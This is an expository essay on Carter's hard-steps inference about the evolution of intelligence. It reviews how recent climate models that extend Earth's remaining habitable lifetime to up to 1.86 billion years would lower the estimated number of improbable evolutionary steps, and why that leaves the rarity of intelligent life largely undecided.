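# Longer biosphere lifetimes as an objection to the hard-steps inference from late intelligence

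## The argument from late intelligence to hard steps

Intelligent life appeared on Earth after most of the planet's habitable time had passed, and several scientists have inferred from this that its evolution required a few very improbable steps. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, object that complex life on land may last up to 1.86 billion more years, while most earlier estimates gave one billion. They argue that intelligence therefore arose less late than it seemed and probably needed fewer such steps.

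### Carter's three cases

The inference comes from the astrophysicist Brandon Carter, who compared two lengths of time in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). Evolution on Earth took about 4 billion years (4 Gyr) to produce a scientific civilisation. The Sun burns hydrogen steadily for about 10 Gyr, which Carter took as the limit on how long Earth could support life. These figures have no obvious connection. Evolution is slow because living systems are complex, while stars burn slowly because gravity is weak. Yet the two figures agree to within a factor of two or so, and Carter thought this needed explaining.

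His explanation depends on the average time evolution would need to produce intelligent observers on a planet like Earth if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely. Nobody knows how to calculate this intrinsic time. It could be much shorter than the time the Sun keeps Earth habitable, about equal to it, or much longer.

Carter set rough equality aside at the start. Two quantities with unrelated causes could differ by many orders of magnitude, so a match would be luck, and he would consider it only if the evidence counted against both other possibilities. He rejected a much shorter intrinsic time for a different reason. If intelligence usually takes, say, 100 million years, it should have appeared while the Earth was young, and Carter could think of no particular reason for so long a delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose one in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for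 the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that for most of the Earth's history, its surface was unfit for humans and for some of the life forms that had to precede them, which would delay intelligence without making it improbable.

That leaves an intrinsic time much longer than the Sun's life. Carter used observer selection, which he had named the anthropic principle, to explain how intelligence that typically needs hundreds of billions of years could have arrived here in four billion. He illustrated it with a barn that is losing wheat to either mice or rats. A trap catches a mouse, which looks like evidence against rats, but the trap is too small to hold a rat. Observers who study their own planet's history have a similarly biased sample, because they can only live on a planet where intelligence evolved in time. On nearly all other planets, the star gives out first. Among the rare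 successes, intelligence is even less likely to arrive very early in the star's life, so observers should expect to find that a good part of the available time has passed, as we do on Earth.

In the discussion printed with the paper, W. H. McCrea of the University of Sussex asked whether evolution would then have to anticipate a catastrophe. Carter replied that the future cut-off had played no part in our past development. Without any such cut-offs, most civilisations would arise far later than ours did, with rare exceptions as early as ours.

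He regarded the argument as strong evidence, though not conclusive, and drew the unwelcome corollary that civilisations like ours are exceedingly rare, even if planets like ours are common. Andrew Watson, an environmental scientist at the University of East Anglia who later extended the model, described the converse case in the university's announcement of his work, *Is there anybody out there?* (2008). If we had found ourselves early in a long habitable period, he said, we would suspect even from this single example that intelligence was quite likely to evolve.

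### What makes a step hard

To make the argument quantitative, Carter divided the evolution of intelligence into steps. He treated each step as a chance event with a fixed probability per unit of time, because natural selection favors immediate advantage in changing surroundings and is not directed at a long-term outcome. He estimated that strong selection steadily directed at the present outcome would have reached it tens of thousands of times sooner than evolution did.

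Many steps are easy in this sense. Even a crude light detector is useful to almost any animal, so eyes were bound to appear quickly on a geological timescale, and steps like that drop out of the calculation. A hard step is a transition needed for intelligence whose expected waiting time is much longer than the habitable time available. Hardness is therefore relative to a deadline, as Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, showed with dice. Two sixes in a row are easy to get in hundreds of throws but count as hard in a dozen. (The average wait is 42 throws, and a dozen give a chance of roughly one in four, so the hard steps of evolution would have to be a good deal worse than this.)

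### From waiting times to a count

Let $T$ be the length of the habitable window, the whole period during which the planet can support the evolution in question. Suppose a step happens at a constant rate $\lambda$. The chance that it has happened by time $t$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$. If the step is hard, so that $\lambda t$ is small throughout the window, this chance is very nearly $\lambda t$, which grows in proportion to time.

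With two hard steps in sequence, the first has to happen at some moment before $t$ and the second between that moment and $t$. Adding up the possibilities gives $\lambda_1 \lambda_2 t^2/2$. West (2008), in *Hello?*, sets out this integration for Watson's version of the model. Each further step adds another power of $t$, so that for $n$ steps

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps by time } t) \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n}{n!}\, t^n .$$

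Observers exist only where the last step came before the window closed. To confine attention to those planets, divide this expression by its own value at $t = T$. All the rates cancel, and what remains is $(t/T)^n$. The average arrival time under that distribution is

$$\bar t = \frac{n}{n+1}\, T .$$

One hard step puts the average arrival halfway through the window, two put it at two thirds, and four at four fifths.

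The least intuitive part of the model is that the rates cancel. With a window of 5 Gyr and two hard steps, whose average waits are 50 Gyr and 5,000 Gyr, about one planet in 20,000 completes both. On those planets each step takes about 1.7 Gyr on average, although one is a hundred times harder than the other. This is because 5 Gyr is short compared with either average wait, so each step is about as likely to happen at one time in the window as at another, and planets that needed the typical wait for either step are not in the sample. If the harder step were ten times harder still, only one planet in 200,000 would succeed, but the timing on the successful planets would not change. The economist Robin Hanson noticed this in 1998, as he recalls in *New Hard Steps Results*.

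The time left over at the end behaves like one more step. The window therefore divides into $n + 1$ stretches, each with the same average length of $T/(n+1)$: one for every hard step, and one for the remaining window, the time from now until the habitable window closes. Since our own arrival marks the last step, the time elapsed should be about $n$ stretches and the remaining window about one. Dividing the one by the other gives

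$$n \approx \frac{\text{elapsed time}}{\text{remaining window}} ,$$

which is the form that Graham and colleagues use. Double the remaining window, and the estimate of $n$ falls by half.

Because the timetable does not depend on how hard the steps are, we cannot infer their difficulty from it, and the overall odds of intelligence remain unknown. Carter gave two examples in 1983. Ten steps, each with an intrinsic waiting time a hundred times the Sun's life, would bring the chance per planet below $10^{-20}$, low enough to make us unique in the visible universe. A single step with a waiting time ten billion times the Sun's life would make us unique in our galaxy, and he did not find a figure of that size implausible.

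### The estimate follows the window

In 1983 the remaining window seemed about as long as the time already elapsed, so the ratio was near one. Carter accepted one or two hard steps and thought that three or more quickly became difficult to reconcile with so much time remaining. By the formula above, a three-step process finishes by the halfway point one time in eight, which is unlikely but far from impossible. Carter's candidates were the establishment of the genetic code and what he called the final breakthrough in cerebral development.

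The low figure surprised him, because the fossil record had given him the impression of a major advance every hundred million years or so, which suggested several tens of hard steps. He considered two explanations. Some unforeseen overheating or overcooling might soon make Earth uninhabitable, in which case $n$ could be large after all. Or most of the apparent steps, such as the development of the placenta, might not have been necessary for civilisation, however improbable they were. He preferred the second explanation and described the first as an ad hoc hypothesis.

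Later authors proposed more steps. The physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler listed ten candidates in 1986, on the principle that a hard step should have happened only once in the history of life. Mills and colleagues compared seven lists published after Carter's first paper and found that each had more than two steps. Hanson also ran the model in reverse. His essay *The Great Filter*, named after whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, uses the spacing of past steps to predict that about 1 Gyr remains. He offered this as a prediction astronomers could check, but it was not very risky, because the climate modellers Ken Caldeira and James Kasting had already published a similar figure in 1992.

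That climate estimate turned an early end to Earth's habitability from an ad hoc hypothesis into the standard view, and the estimated number of hard steps rose accordingly.

| Estimate | Habitable window | Remaining window | $n$ | Proposed hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, 1983 | about 10 Gyr | about equal to the time elapsed | 1 or 2 | genetic code; final development of the brain |
| Carter, 2007 | about 6 Gyr | about 1 Gyr | 4 to 8, best fit 6 | origin of life; cyanobacteria; cells with nuclei; sexual reproduction; large animals; human civilisation |
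| Watson, 2008 | about 5 Gyr | about 1 Gyr | below 10, best guess 4 | bacteria; complex cells; specialised cells; intelligence with language |

With five sixths of the window gone, the ratio of elapsed to remaining time alone gives five hard steps. Carter leaned towards six because of the fossil record, in which the palaeontologist J. William Schopf had identified four major transitions between the origin of life and humans. Photosynthetic cyanobacteria appeared about 3.5 Gyr ago. Cells with nuclei were certainly present 1.8 Gyr ago and may date back to 2.5 Gyr ago. Sexual reproduction followed about 1.2 Gyr ago and large animals about 0.6 Gyr ago. The gaps average about 0.8 Gyr, close to the time thought to remain, as the model requires. The origin of life fits less well because its first traces appear so soon after Earth became habitable. To explain this, Carter adopted the physicist Paul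 Davies's suggestion that life began on Mars, which was habitable earlier, and reached Earth on meteorites. If life began on Earth, he would count its origin as easy and keep five hard steps.

Watson (2008), in *Implications of an anthropic model of evolution for emergence of complex life*, derived a probability distribution for the date of every hard step, not just the last, and his best guess was that there were four. He assumed a window that opened 4 Gyr ago, when the heavy bombardment of the early Earth ended, and will close 1 Gyr from now. Humans therefore arrived 4 Gyr into a 5 Gyr window, which is exactly when the last of four hard steps would occur on average. *On the origin and evolution of life in the Galaxy* (McCabe and Lucas, 2010) retraces Watson's reasoning.

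Watson also tried the model on seven transitions from a well-known list by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry: protocells, chromosomes, bacteria, complex cells, sex, specialised cells and language. They fit poorly because the earliest three all fall within the first half billion years. Treating those three as a single step leaves five, and McCabe and Lucas confirmed that five fit much better. Combining them is reasonable, but the idea came from the dates, so the better fit supports the model less than a successful prediction would have. Watson also proposed choosing steps by looking for major reorganisations of the planet's chemistry, which pointed to the two boundaries geologists draw at about 2.5 and 0.54 Gyr ago.

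According to the university's announcement, each of Watson's four steps had a 10 per cent chance or less of occurring, so the chance of intelligence emerging over four billion years was under 0.01 per cent. Both figures are upper limits, and the timing of the steps does not provide a lower limit. Watson called his model "very idealized" in the Space.com article *Intelligence*.

The estimated number of hard steps is also uncertain. In a 5 Gyr window, a process with only one hard step would finish in the last fifth one time in five, and a process with two would do so more than a third of the time. Carter warned against taking the best fit within his range of four to eight too seriously, because the scatter in the date of each step is at least as large as the average gap between steps. He wrote that if the remaining window turned out to be 2 Gyr or more, two steps would be "a better bet" than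 five or six.

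## How long Earth will stay habitable, and for what kind of life

Climate models are needed to estimate whether the remaining window is 2 Gyr or more, and the answer depends on what has to survive. The 1 Gyr figure in Carter's and Watson's later calculations comes from an estimate for land plants. Animals that breathe oxygen have a separate limit, and liquid water may outlast both. In NASA's *Under the bright lights of an aging sun*, the climate modeller Eric Wolf notes that a planet can keep water on its surface and still have a climate unfriendly to humans.

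### How a brighter Sun removes carbon dioxide

The Sun brightens steadily as it burns hydrogen. According to Lovelock and Whitfield's *Life span of the biosphere* (1982), its output has risen by about 30 per cent since Earth formed. The formula used in Haqq-Misra and Wolf's *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (2026) implies that Earth will receive 9 per cent more sunlight than today in 1 Gyr and 20 per cent more in 2 Gyr.

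A slow circulation of carbon between rock, air and sea has nevertheless helped keep the climate mild. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide (CO2), which dissolves in rain and makes it slightly acidic. The rain breaks down silicate rock (silicate weathering), and rivers carry the dissolved products to the sea, where they end up as calcium carbonate on the seabed. Plate movements drag some of this carbonate into the mantle, and volcanoes return its carbon to the air. Warmth usually speeds up weathering, so a warmer Earth loses CO2 faster than volcanoes supply it. This weakens the greenhouse effect, and the planet cools until loss and supply match again. The adjustment takes about half a million years, which is quick compared with the brightening of the Sun.

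This thermostat is a danger to plants, because they need CO2 to grow. If weathering responds strongly to warmth, CO2 will eventually fall too low for photosynthesis, and plants will die of CO2 starvation. If it responds weakly, they will keep their CO2 but overheat. Modellers usually write the weathering rate $W$ as

$$\frac{W}{W_0} = e^{(T-T_0)/T_e}\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta},$$

where $T$ is the mean surface temperature, $p$ is the pressure of CO2 in the soil, and the subscript 0 marks pre-industrial values. $T_e$ is the warming that multiplies the rate by $e$, or about 2.7, so a small $T_e$ means a strong response. The exponent $\beta$ measures the response to CO2. Over long periods weathering has to match the volcanic supply. If that supply stays constant, the left side equals 1, and

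$$\frac{p}{p_0} = e^{-(T-T_0)/(\beta T_e)} .$$

Only the product $\beta T_e$ matters here. Caldeira and Kasting's 1992 values were equivalent to a $T_e$ of 13.7 °C and a $\beta$ of 0.25. With these values, 10 °C of warming leaves about a twentieth of the CO2 in the soil. Almost half remains with the values that Graham and colleagues take from more recent work, 31 °C and 0.41. This difference causes much of the disagreement about the future of plants.

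### From 100 million years to a billion

Lovelock and Whitfield thought CO2 was already close to its lower limit. In their model, it fell below 150 parts per million (ppm) in only 0.1 Gyr. They took that concentration as the minimum for C3 plants, which include nearly all trees and make up most of the world's vegetation, and assumed the rest of the biosphere would die out with them.

Ten years later, Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, pointed out that C4 plants, such as maize and sugar cane, can live on far less CO2 because they concentrate it inside their leaves, around the enzyme that captures it. They set the limit at 10 ppm, improved the treatment of the greenhouse effect, and included the influence of living things on weathering. In their model, CO2 fell below the limit after 0.9 Gyr. Heat would otherwise have killed the plants at 1.5 Gyr, when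 the mean temperature reached 50 °C (323 K). The oceans could be gone within another 1 Gyr, about 2.5 Gyr from now.

Their paper raised the estimate of the biosphere's remaining lifetime ninefold. Ten later estimates that Graham and colleagues list fall between 0.5 and 1.3 Gyr, but seven of them kept the 1992 temperature response, and most kept the same limits for plants. Haqq-Misra and Wolf add that the climate calculations largely derive from one family of simple models, so the studies are not independent.

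### How long the water lasts

Earth can lose its oceans in two ways. In a moist greenhouse, water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere, where sunlight splits it. The hydrogen escapes to space, and the oceans slowly disappear. In a runaway greenhouse, warming and evaporation reinforce each other until the oceans have evaporated.

A runaway is possible because an atmosphere saturated with water vapour cannot radiate more than about 282 watts per square metre, however hot the surface becomes. A planet that absorbs more than this keeps heating up. Older models treated the atmosphere as a single saturated column. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte, Forget and colleagues, 2013) used a three-dimensional model with winds and clouds. In this model, dry air sank over the subtropics and let these regions radiate more than the limit. Clouds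 added to the warming, because they formed higher up as the planet warmed and trapped more heat than they reflected. The runaway began when average sunlight reached 375 watts per square metre, against 341 today. Sunlight will reach that level in only about 1.1 Gyr, though this is later than the column models had suggested. The upper atmosphere stayed cold and dry until then, so no moist greenhouse came before the runaway.

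Another three-dimensional model gave a much later date. Wolf and Toon (2015), in *The evolution of habitable climates under the brightening sun*, kept CO2 near its present level and increased the sunlight. The simulated Earth warmed gradually until sunlight was 10 per cent above today's level, then jumped to a mean temperature above 57 °C at 12.5 per cent. Serious loss of water to space began at 19 per cent, about 2.1 Gyr from now, and there was no runaway greenhouse even at 21 per cent.

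Complex life has less than 2.1 Gyr left. Temperatures jump past 57 °C some 1.3 or 1.4 Gyr from now, exceeding the 50 °C limit that most biosphere models set for plants.

The two models differ widely even under nearly identical conditions. With 10 per cent more sunlight and roughly present-day CO2, Leconte and colleagues' model gives a mean temperature of about 62 °C, while Wolf's model gives 34 °C in a 2018 study. Nobody has settled which is more accurate. If the hotter model is right, a runaway greenhouse will make the surface uninhabitable at about 1.1 Gyr, so plants cannot survive as long as the longer estimates suggest.

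### Weaker weathering and hardier plants

Laboratory experiments show that silicates dissolve much faster when warm, but the effect may be weaker across a whole continent, because extra warmth makes less difference where fresh rock or flowing water is scarce. Krissansen-Totton and Catling (2017), in *Constraining climate sensitivity and continental versus seafloor weathering*, fitted a model of the carbon cycle to evidence about past climates and found a $T_e$ of 17 to 48 °C for the continents, compared with the 5 to 15 °C that modellers had generally assumed.

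Graham and colleagues built this weaker response into a model with separate C3 and C4 plants. The model reproduces the old lifetime of 0.9 Gyr when it uses the 1992 weathering values and the 10 ppm limit. In their photosynthesis model, C4 plants survive down to 2.9 ppm, and this change alone extends the lifetime to 1.3 Gyr. The newer weathering values extend it to 1.8 Gyr under either CO2 limit, and heat becomes the cause of death.

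Plants are part of the reason. Roots and fungi keep CO2 about ten times more concentrated in the soil than in the air, which speeds weathering. As plants decline, the soil loses much of that CO2, weathering slows, and volcanic CO2 can build up in the air again. In the run with the newer values, C3 plants die out after 0.8 Gyr and C4 plants begin to decline. Atmospheric CO2 falls more slowly, stops falling at about 1.1 Gyr and then rises. It starts to fall again only at 1.6 Gyr, when the mean temperature has passed 54 °C, and the plants overheat before the CO2 runs out.

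The authors derive their lower count of hard steps from a lifetime of 1.86 Gyr, the longest in their range. It occurs where $\beta T_e$ is 7.3 °C, at the boundary between starvation and overheating. Larger values of $\beta T_e$ bring the lifetime down to 1.66 Gyr, and the smallest they tried gives 0.55 Gyr.

These figures also depend on a generous heat limit of 65 °C (338 K). It comes from a grass that grows near hot springs and stayed healthy for weeks while its roots were kept at that temperature for ten hours a day. The grass tolerated this only when its roots contained a particular fungus infected with a virus. Returning to a limit of 50 °C can shorten the estimated lifetimes by a few hundred million years. But 50 °C is clearly too low as an absolute limit, since a shrub in Death Valley photosynthesises best at 47 °C. Plants also have time to adapt, since C4 photosynthesis has evolved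 at least 62 times, probably all within the last 35 million years.

### Two extremes in three dimensions

Graham and colleagues still used a climate model that treats the whole Earth as a single point. Haqq-Misra and Wolf found that such models warm more than their own three-dimensional model as sunlight increases. They ran 29 simulations, each with a fixed combination of sunlight and CO2, until the climate settled. They then traced two extreme paths through the results instead of modeling weathering.

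Under strong weathering, the mean temperature stays at its present 15 °C and CO2 falls as far as necessary, to 34 ppm after 1 Gyr and 6 ppm after 1.5 Gyr. It passes the traditional limit of 10 ppm at 1.35 Gyr. A thermostat this perfect removes CO2 faster than the one in the 1992 model, so the gain over 0.9 Gyr must come mainly from the climate model. With a limit of 2.9 ppm the plants last 1.64 Gyr. (The paper's introduction assigns this limit to C3 plants, but Graham and colleagues derived it for C4 plants; C3 plants need roughly 30 to 100 ppm.)

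The upper figure for strong weathering, 1.84 Gyr, requires plants that can live on 1 ppm of CO2. The candidates are cacti and other succulents, which take in CO2 at night and in some cases recycle the CO2 they release, and water plants that can use dissolved bicarbonate. Haqq-Misra and Wolf call this limit tentative, and no one has yet done the laboratory work that could confirm it.

Under weak weathering, CO2 stays at 400 ppm and the planet heats up, passing 50 °C at 1.68 Gyr and 65 °C at 1.87 Gyr. The second date is close to Graham and colleagues' maximum, but both dates are imprecise because they are linearly interpolated between simulations at 1.5 Gyr, with a mean of 36 °C, and 2 Gyr, with a mean of 75 °C. Wolf and Toon found an abrupt jump in temperature with an earlier version of the model. If the jump comes just after 1.5 Gyr, the planet would pass both limits then.

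The figure of 1.87 Gyr isn't really a maximum either. One of the 29 simulations, set 2 Gyr from now, has 11 ppm of CO2 in the air and a mean temperature of 27 °C, so C4 plants could live there even by the traditional limits. A weathering response between the two extremes might lead to such a climate.

### Is the response really weak?

Graham and colleagues had left out the CO2 removed by water seeping through the basalt of the ocean floor. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025) added it in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*. The predicted lifetime changed little if this removal responded weakly to temperature, but a strong response shortened it by about 0.3 Gyr, to 1.5 Gyr, and made CO2 starvation the cause of death again. Zhu and colleagues consider a lifetime of more than 1 Gyr very likely across a wide range of assumptions about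 the seafloor.

Their results for volcanoes are less reassuring than the title suggests. They varied the supply of CO2 at random and ran 10,000 simulations for each setting, all with strong seafloor weathering. Plants died out before 0.8 Gyr in fewer than 1 per cent of runs with small variations, but in 84 per cent of runs with the largest. An intermediate setting best matched reconstructions of the past billion years, and plants died out early in a sizable share of its runs. They conclude only that the chance of a lifetime below 1 Gyr is less than one half. The method probably overstates the danger, because volcanic output often drops almost to zero at high settings.

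The larger doubt concerns weathering on land. Deng, Yang and Guo (2022), in *A global temperature control of silicate weathering intensity*, compiled 3,828 samples of river sediment from six continents and compared their chemical alteration with 20 features of the surrounding land. Mean temperature had the strongest correlation, at 0.60, while the correlation with rainfall was only 0.21. Graham and colleagues translate the result into a $T_e$ of about 12 °C, close to the old assumption, and acknowledge that it keeps CO2 starvation possible. However, the sediments show how thoroughly rock has broken down, while future CO2 depends on how fast rock breaks down. Even a $T_e$ of 12 °C need not restore the old lifetime, because combining it with a $\beta$ of 0.41 gives a product of about 5 °C, which means more than 1.3 Gyr in Graham and colleagues' model.

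For a while this was the only recent study to find a strong response. *Paleogeographic controls on Phanerozoic weathering rates and implications for climate regulation* (Graham, Cael and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the 2024 lifetime paper, has since added evidence on the same side. It uses simulated climates with randomly arranged continents. If temperature controls weathering, more land in the tropics should cool the planet. Broken-up continents should cool it if weathering depends on the flow of water instead, which would make the thermostat weaker. Over the past 480 million years, temperatures followed the pattern expected if temperature controls weathering, except between about 295 and 200 million years ago, when most land formed the supercontinent Pangaea. The test relies on uncertain maps of ancient continents and assumes that volcanoes supplied CO2 at a fairly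 steady rate. It doesn't provide a new estimate of the biosphere's lifetime, but it makes CO2 starvation more plausible than it seemed in 2024.

### Oxygen may run out first

Animals could disappear while plants survive. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, modelled the cycles of carbon, oxygen, phosphorus and sulphur together. They started about 400,000 runs 600 million years ago with randomly chosen settings, kept the 4,787 that ended up resembling today's Earth, and continued those into the future. Oxygen stayed above 1 per cent of its present level for another 1.08 Gyr on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14 Gyr. It declined mainly because heat and a shortage of CO2 together cut photosynthesis. When they kept the Sun's brightness constant, oxygen showed no long-term decline.

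The collapse is so fast that a threshold of 10 per cent gives nearly the same date, 1.05 Gyr. People could not breathe the air even at that threshold, so these dates are somewhat late for large animals.

This is the most direct challenge to a longer window for intelligent life, but it depends partly on how the dispute over weathering is resolved. According to Graham and colleagues, the model used a $T_e$ of 8 to 22 °C, and most of that range implies a stronger weathering response than recent estimates support. If CO2 declines more slowly, oxygen may last longer too. Heat would still limit photosynthesis, though, and longer-lived land plants might not help much. When Ozaki and Reinhard removed land plants from the model, oxygen lasted almost as long, 1.04 Gyr. The studies with longer plant lifetimes do not show whether oxygen would last longer, because Graham and colleagues held it at its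 present level and Haqq-Misra and Wolf did not model it.

The estimates below all assume that no one intervenes, for instance with sunshades in space.

| What ends | Estimate | Time from now | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land plants, by CO2 starvation | Lovelock and Whitfield | 0.1 Gyr | CO2 below 150 ppm |
| | Caldeira and Kasting | 0.9 Gyr | below 10 ppm |
| | Haqq-Misra and Wolf, strong weathering | 1.35 to 1.84 Gyr | below 10 ppm to below 1 ppm |
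| | Zhu and colleagues, strong seafloor weathering | about 1.5 Gyr | below 2.9 ppm |
| Land plants, by heat | Caldeira and Kasting | 1.5 Gyr | mean above 50 °C |
| | Graham and colleagues | 1.6 to 1.86 Gyr | mean above 65 °C |
| | Haqq-Misra and Wolf, weak weathering | 1.68 to 1.87 Gyr | mean above 50 °C to above 65 °C |
| Oxygen-breathing animals | Ozaki and Reinhard | 1.08 ± 0.14 Gyr | oxygen below 1 per cent of today's level |
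| Surface water | Leconte and colleagues | about 1.1 Gyr | runaway greenhouse begins |
| | Wolf and Toon | about 2.1 Gyr | serious water loss in a moist greenhouse |
| | Caldeira and Kasting | about 2.5 Gyr | oceans gone |

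## What a longer window changes in the inference and what it leaves standing

Graham and colleagues get their lower count of hard steps by dividing the time evolution needed to produce humans by the time the biosphere has left. They take the first figure as 4.4 Gyr because water was flowing on Earth by 4.4 Gyr ago. With 1 Gyr remaining, the ratio is 4.4, in line with earlier estimates of four or five steps. With 1.86 Gyr remaining, it is about 2.4, and they suggest that two or three steps may be a better estimate.

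The same division gives other answers for other lifetimes:

| Remaining window | What ends it | $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 Gyr | CO2 starvation (Caldeira and Kasting) | 4.9 |
| 1.1 Gyr | runaway greenhouse (Leconte and colleagues) | 4.0 |
| 1.35 Gyr | CO2 below 10 ppm (Haqq-Misra and Wolf) | 3.3 |
| 1.86 Gyr | extinction of land plants, longest estimate (Graham and colleagues) | 2.4 |
| 2.1 Gyr | serious loss of water to space (Wolf and Toon) | 2.1 |

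The estimated number of hard steps, $n$, falls below three only if the window stays open for about another 1.5 Gyr. If intelligence needs oxygen-breathing animals, and oxygen collapses in 1.08 Gyr as Ozaki and Reinhard calculate, $n$ stays at about four however long plants survive. The date the window opened matters less. Graham and colleagues allow that heavy bombardment may have prevented lasting habitability until 3.9 Gyr ago, which would lower their estimate from 2.4 to 2.1.

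### How much one arrival date can show

The division picks out the number of steps whose average finishing time matches our own arrival. It gives no idea of how badly other numbers fit. That depends on the probability density for finishing at time $t$ in a window of length $T$:

$$p(t \mid n) = \frac{n\,t^{\,n-1}}{T^{\,n}} .$$

Dividing the value for five steps by the value for two gives $2.5\,(t/T)^3$. If 1 Gyr remains, $T$ is 5.4 Gyr, and five steps fit the time of our arrival 1.35 times as well as two. If 1.86 Gyr remains, $T$ is 6.26 Gyr, and five steps fit 0.87 times as well as two. Someone who began with even odds between two steps and five would give five a probability of 57 per cent under the old lifetime estimate and 46 per cent under the new one.

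The longer lifetime reverses the preference, but the preference was slight to begin with. Simpson's *The longevity of habitable planets and the development of intelligent life* made this point about the old figures. With humans arriving 4 Gyr into a 5 Gyr window, the best-fitting number of steps does about twice as well as a single step. Under the Akaike information criterion, which penalises a model for each quantity it has to fit, the model with an adjustable number of steps scored 0.75 relative to the one-step model. The criterion is meant for samples larger than one, but a two-to-one advantage is weak evidence even without the penalty.

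Carter wrote that a remaining window of 2 Gyr or more would favour two steps, but that this evidence could not be overwhelming because the predicted dates are so widely scattered. A two-step process can easily finish more than 1 Gyr before or after its average date.

The extra time counts more heavily against large numbers of hard steps than against small ones. Carter had originally expected the number to be very large. Under the old lifetime, the best-fitting number is five, and twenty steps fit the timing of our arrival about five times worse. Under the longer lifetime, the best-fitting number is three, and twenty steps fit sixty times worse.

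### The origin of life as a first step

The model also predicts the timing of the earlier steps. Hard steps are evenly spaced on average, and the time left after the last one has the same average length. If about 2 Gyr remains, a hard first step should therefore have taken about 2 Gyr. Life appeared sooner than that, so a longer future makes it less likely that the origin of life was a hard step.

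Graham and colleagues tested this by asking how surprising the date of the origin of life would be if it were the first of $n$ hard steps. The chance that the first step happens by time $t$ is $1-(1-t/T)^n$, which they doubled to allow for a surprisingly early or late date. In their earliest dating, Earth became habitable 4.316 Gyr ago and life was present 4.28 Gyr ago, based on possible microfossils from a hydrothermal vent. That leaves 36 million years for life to begin. They report a significance of 6.5 per cent with five steps and 1 Gyr remaining, and 2.9 per cent with two steps and 1.86 Gyr remaining, although their formula gives 2.3 per cent for the second case. Only the second case falls below the usual 5 per cent threshold.

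They call the evidence weak. Given the dates, life could have taken anywhere from almost no time to 800 million years to begin, and the upper end is consistent with both versions of the model. Even with two steps, the result is significant only if life took less than 79 million years to begin.

The test also changes both the length of the window and the number of steps. With the longer window and five steps, the significance is 5.7 per cent, still above the threshold. Most of the drop therefore comes from assuming two steps instead of five, and our arrival date gives hardly any reason to prefer two.

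Zhu and colleagues report a stronger result from a separate statistical model by the astronomer David Kipping. If chemical traces in ancient zircon crystals show that life existed 4.1 Gyr ago, a remaining window of 1.86 Gyr gives odds of about ten to one that life begins easily on planets like Earth. Ten to one is the conventional threshold for strong evidence, and the odds fall below it if the window is 1 Gyr. Zhu and colleagues do not say how far below, so the longer window may have raised the odds only a little.

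Even if life originates easily, later steps could still be hard. In the version of the two-step scenario that Carter found most plausible, photosynthetic bacteria arise easily and the first hard step is the evolution of cells with a nucleus. The dates fit a long window quite well, since two steps in 6.26 Gyr would put the first about 2.3 Gyr ago on average, and Carter's dates for such cells run from 2.5 to 1.8 Gyr ago. Simple life would then be common in the universe, but intelligent life could still be extremely rare.

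### Fewer steps can still be very hard

The odds of completing the steps depend on how long each one takes on average, as well as on how many there are. In a 6.26 Gyr window, five steps with average waits of 50 Gyr each would all occur on about one planet in four million. Two steps with average waits of 100,000 Gyr each would both occur on one in 500 million. Graham and colleagues suggest that fewer steps may make intelligence more common, but add that it could be extremely rare even with only one.

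Carter's original case for rarity also assumed a much longer future than any of the new climate models allow. According to Feoli and Rampone's *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?*, he placed our arrival about 40 per cent of the way through the window, with some 6 Gyr left. Even a single hard step would, on average, finish later than that, halfway through the window. He still concluded that civilisations like ours were exceedingly rare.

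The main evidence against easy intelligence is the time that has already passed. If intelligence depends on one chance event with an average wait of 1 Gyr, the probability density for a wait of 4.4 Gyr is only 0.012 per Gyr. If the event is extremely hard, and we look only at planets where it happened in time, every date in the window is equally likely and the density is $1/T$, where $T$ is the length of the window. The hard version fits our arrival 15 times better if 1 Gyr remains and 13 times better if 1.86 Gyr remains, so nearly doubling the remaining time hardly changes the comparison.

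A much longer window would change the inference, because observers produced by a hard step should rarely appear near the beginning. The window would have to be about 80 Gyr long for the two versions to fit equally well, but the Sun will become a red giant in about 5 Gyr. Even if Earth stayed habitable until then, the hard version would fit about nine times better. So if the window began 4.4 Gyr ago, no discovery about Earth's future climate could refute rarity by showing that we arrived early.

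### What the other dates add

A single arrival date gives little evidence about the number of steps, but the fossil record supplies several more dates. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) used these dates to estimate how hard each step was. They chose four transitions in advance: the origins of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. They then looked for the average waiting times that would best explain the dates, given that observers can only see histories in which every transition happened in time.

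The prior for each transition's average wait ranged from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion Gyr, with every order of magnitude equally likely. The transition dates nearly rule out very short waits, but because of observer selection they cannot rule out very long ones. Assuming the biosphere has 1 Gyr left, taking the dates of all four transitions into account lowered the probability that a planet like Earth had a better than 1 per cent chance of producing intelligence from 18 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

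This result depends only slightly on when the window closes. Another run, with about 1.5 Gyr remaining, gave a probability of 0.27 per cent, but it also used earlier dates for life and sex, so the longer window accounts for only part of the difference. For very hard steps, the probability density of the observed dates is proportional to $1/T^n$. Extending the remaining window from 1 to 1.86 Gyr therefore cuts the support for four very hard steps by a little less than half. By comparison, the dates had lowered the probability that the chance was better than 1 per cent by a factor of 600.

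The assumptions about waiting times matter much more. The dates fit an average wait of a thousand Gyr as well as one of a billion Gyr, so any conclusion that intelligence is rare by many orders of magnitude comes from the range of waits allowed at the start. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated how far they would have to narrow that range to weaken their result. With three transitions, they would have to rule out average waits above 40 Gyr to get even a 10 per cent probability that the chance of intelligence evolving was better than one in ten. They consider such a limit unreasonable, since nobody knows how the transitions happened. That is a judgement about biology, which a longer future for Earth neither supports nor undermines.

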